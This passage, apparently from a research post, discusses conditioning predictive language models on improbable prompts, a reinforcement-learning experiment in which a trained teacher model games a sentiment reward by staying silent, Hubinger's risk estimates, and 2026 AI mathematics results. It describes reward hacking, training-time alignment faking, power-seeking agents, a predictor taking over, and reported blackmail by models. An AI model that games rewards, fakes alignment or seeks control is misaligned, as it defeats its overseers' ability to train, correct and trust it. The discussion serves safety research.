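More data hardly helps. It rules out the simplest events by making them familiar, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. The paper compares the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. A research page from 2050 is both simple and new, since a short program can recognise the date and nobody has yet seen a real one. A system given both an improbable prompt and a reward would therefore be unusually unconstrained in how it pursued the reward.

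The theorem shows that a policy of this kind exists and incurs only a small penalty, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The policy is dangerous only if getting close to the maximum reward requires doing something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal. The theorem also assumes a model that considers every possible program, which no real network does.

### The teacher who said nothing

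Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model. One copy played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher. The teacher was rewarded when a small sentiment program scored the student's replies as positive. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation because they had trouble tuning the usual penalty.

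With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the sentiment program scored its empty replies as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used much of its budget to establish this pattern. After that, staying silent used almost none, because silence was the natural continuation of a silent conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewards into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was not enough for complete silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to get as close as it could.

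A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the base model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. The effect didn't weaken in longer conversations, where empty replies were about as frequent as before with the smaller budget and more frequent with the larger one.

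When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge, and the reward was easy to exploit. There were also only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because its teacher earned much less reward than the others. The experiment is a good demonstration of how a small, one-time divergence from the untrained model can commit a model to a simple pattern. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, which is a step in the theory that Cohen and colleagues say they didn't verify. A teacher that stays silent is also very different from one that seizes control of its reward.

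They propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible accounts of how the people behave and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any account gives it. If three accounts give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as one of the accounts is true, a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people.

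Nobody knows how to build this efficiently. It would also work badly with the original method. Plausible models of today's mathematicians would make different predictions about nearly every line of a proof that P ≠ NP, so the imitator would keep asking for help from people who don't have the proof. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach limits ability, and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

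### Hubinger's reassessment

In November 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lowered Hubinger's estimate of the chance that prediction training alone would cause catastrophic misalignment to 1–5%, from 5–10% at the start of 2024. Models had grown a great deal by then, but training them only to predict had still produced predictors rather than agents with plans of their own. This supports the 2023 paper's claim that predictors are comparatively safe to train.

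Hubinger had given higher estimates for two dangers from reinforcement learning: a 10–15% chance that it would accidentally select a misaligned character from those the predictor can imitate, and a 20–25% chance that a lot of training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, would produce agents that seek power. The essay gives no new figures for either.

The first danger is a version of the argument about improbable conditions. Hubinger distinguishes AI characters borrowed from fiction, which have less than human ability, from those that imitate a real superintelligence. Either kind can be aligned or misaligned. Reinforcement learning selects the fictional characters in a weak model and the superintelligent ones in a stronger model that can simulate them well.

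Suppose the superintelligent characters start with 1% of the probability. In a weak model, they succeed at 10% of tasks and the fictional ones at 30%. Conditioning on success at five independent tasks reduces the superintelligent characters' share to about 0.004%. If a stronger model plays them well enough to succeed at 80% of tasks, while the fictional ones stay at 30%, the same five successes raise their share to 58%. These figures are invented to illustrate how a modest advantage compounds over many tasks. The rewards favour the aligned superintelligence over the misaligned one only if graders can tell the two apart.

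The second danger is that the model could no longer be understood as a predictor at all. Hubinger thinks a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out a character that the base model could already play, and this was still largely the situation in 2025. Enough training on long tasks could instead build a single agent with lasting goals. That agent might pretend to be aligned during training to protect its goals, and training based only on results would then create no pressure to change them.

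### Can a model play something it has never read?

A reader named Adrià objected in the comments that the training data contains no real superintelligence, so a misaligned character should be about as capable as a person and misbehave in ways people can check. Adrià argued that it would take a great deal of selection to reach the model's guess about a superintelligence, and that the result would more likely be incoherent text that sounds clever. Another reader expected something like a science fiction story.

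Hubinger replied that the four characters were a simplification and that the real range is "much more continuous". Reaching a literal prediction of a superintelligence would take a lot of optimisation, but companies will apply a lot. Conditioning on greater ability would still change which characters are likely, even if none matched the fourth exactly. Hubinger also found it worrying that the misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, was so crude, because it suggested training had not yet selected very hard for ability.

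Adrià's objection is a good reason to doubt that a perfect schemer would suddenly appear. It is a weaker reason to think that training data limits a model's ability, because models now write proofs that no person had found and so weren't in any training data. If training on reward can improve mathematical skill beyond what's in the data, it may do the same for other skills, including deception where deception is rewarded.

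Readers also disagreed about whether reinforcement learning adds any ability. One pointed to research in which base models solved more problems than their reward-trained versions when both had many attempts at each. That would fit the conditioning view well, since it suggests that training had only made existing answers more common. Another doubted that a base model could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with any number of attempts. Someone replied that it must succeed eventually with unlimited attempts, so the useful question is how many it needs.

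For long proofs, the base model would probably need too many attempts for anyone to run. If a proof has 100 difficult steps and the base model gets each right 1 time in 10, it needs about 10^100 attempts. The conditioning formula could still describe the trained model correctly, but nobody could confirm this by sampling from the base model.

Others questioned whether a pure predictor would stay safe, because users could ask it to predict an intelligent agent pursuing a goal, which is much the same as what reinforcement learning does. One reader argued that a sufficiently strong predictor might come to care about things other than the next prediction, and would give a wrong answer if that let it take over. But the reader thought that even text-trained networks vastly larger than today's would probably not do so. Hubinger's lower estimate allows some chance of this.

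### How the results of 2026 came about

AI systems produced a lot of better-than-human mathematics in 2026, so their makers' accounts show whether anyone needed the kind of prompt proposed in 2022. The most useful account is OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. The conjecture, which is about fifty years old, is that in any network of points joined by lines, if no single line is the only link between two parts of the network, some collection of loops uses every line exactly twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it in July 2026, and Carmesin confirmed that the proof is correct in *The cycle double cover theorem*.

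The prompt states the problem precisely, lists kinds of partial progress that don't count, and lets the model use up to 64 agents in parallel. Some agents must look for errors in every candidate proof, and the model must spend at least eight hours on the problem before giving up. The prompt doesn't include a future date, a journal page or a brilliant invented author.

One line of the prompt does resemble the 2022 proposals. OpenAI told the model to "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists" and not to answer that the conjecture was open. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of the prompt as scaffolding to get the model to make the necessary effort. The article adds that models often try to avoid such problems by citing people's failed attempts. Text about a famous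 open problem usually ends without a proof, so a model trained on such text needs some information that makes a proof more likely.

This is a very mild form of conditioning. The line is openly an assumption, so the model doesn't have to work out who faked a page, and the line doesn't identify an author. But it has the same weakness as any request for a complete proof, because a convincing fake proof fits the assumption as well as a sound one. The agents that look for errors are meant to make fakes less likely.

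Checking matters even when experts are involved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on ten research problems in February. OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, and had at first believed another that it later judged wrong.

Later results came from stronger models and, in some cases, far more computing. In August, an early version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems with no progress on their main question for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

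The Navier-Stokes proof in September took much more. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at a time, and the Navier-Stokes work alone used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI had its model attempt all six open Millennium Prize problems, including P versus NP, and a researcher there said they hadn't expected it to solve any. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours and that the Lean version took another 17 hours.

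It is less clear how far this proof went beyond the training data. Two mathematicians had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen this work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

In October, each result again took a modest amount of computing, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Of the results, 42% came with complete Lean certificates. By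 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was an exception to the standard procedure.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of these 372 results, so we can't rule out that improbable prompts played a part in the others. But the published accounts attribute the successes to stronger models, computing, parallel work and checking. The documented cases succeeded without anyone pretending that the answer already existed in a journal.

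The role of reward is harder to establish. For the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits general methods of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* adds that OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning system to train an agent for ordinary computer tasks. On the hardest Olympiad problem, the model admitted that it had no solution, as a developer would hope if a fake solution earned less reward than giving up. The October announcement gives no such details about the newer model's training. Reinforcement learning very likely contributed heavily to the results of 2026, but outsiders can't tell which rewards OpenAI used.

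### Is the problem obsolete?

For formal mathematics, conditioning on improbable observations now looks unnecessary. Users can ask the model directly for a proof, let it make many attempts, and use Lean to reject the invalid ones. Training the model with a reward for proofs that Lean accepts also selects for valid proofs, a condition that users wanted to impose through prompts but couldn't.

Most worries about the method concern other subjects, such as plans for making AI safe, where the grader is a person or another model. There, the thousand-to-one ratio in favour of the fake may remain after training. Training with a reward also removes one of the weakest assumptions in the argument about a hidden AI, which is that the AI foresaw what users would prompt for and arranged for the page to appear. Under a reward, a manipulative character only has to write text that graders like.

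However, rewarding excellent work doesn't by itself favour manipulation. An honest and capable AI character can earn the same reward as a manipulative one, and if it does, the training text still determines how likely the model is to play each character. The experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some support to this, because the effect of training on text about well-behaved AI partly survived chatbot training. Improving the text about AI in a model's training data may therefore help even if developers later train the model on rewards.

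The conditioning argument is most useful for models that have had moderate amounts of reinforcement learning and for tasks where a faked result can pass as real. If enough training on long tasks turns a model into an agent, it no longer helps to ask which author the model is predicting. We may not be able to tell from its answers in training that this has happened, because a model predicting a helpful assistant and an agent whose goal is to look like one can give the same answers.
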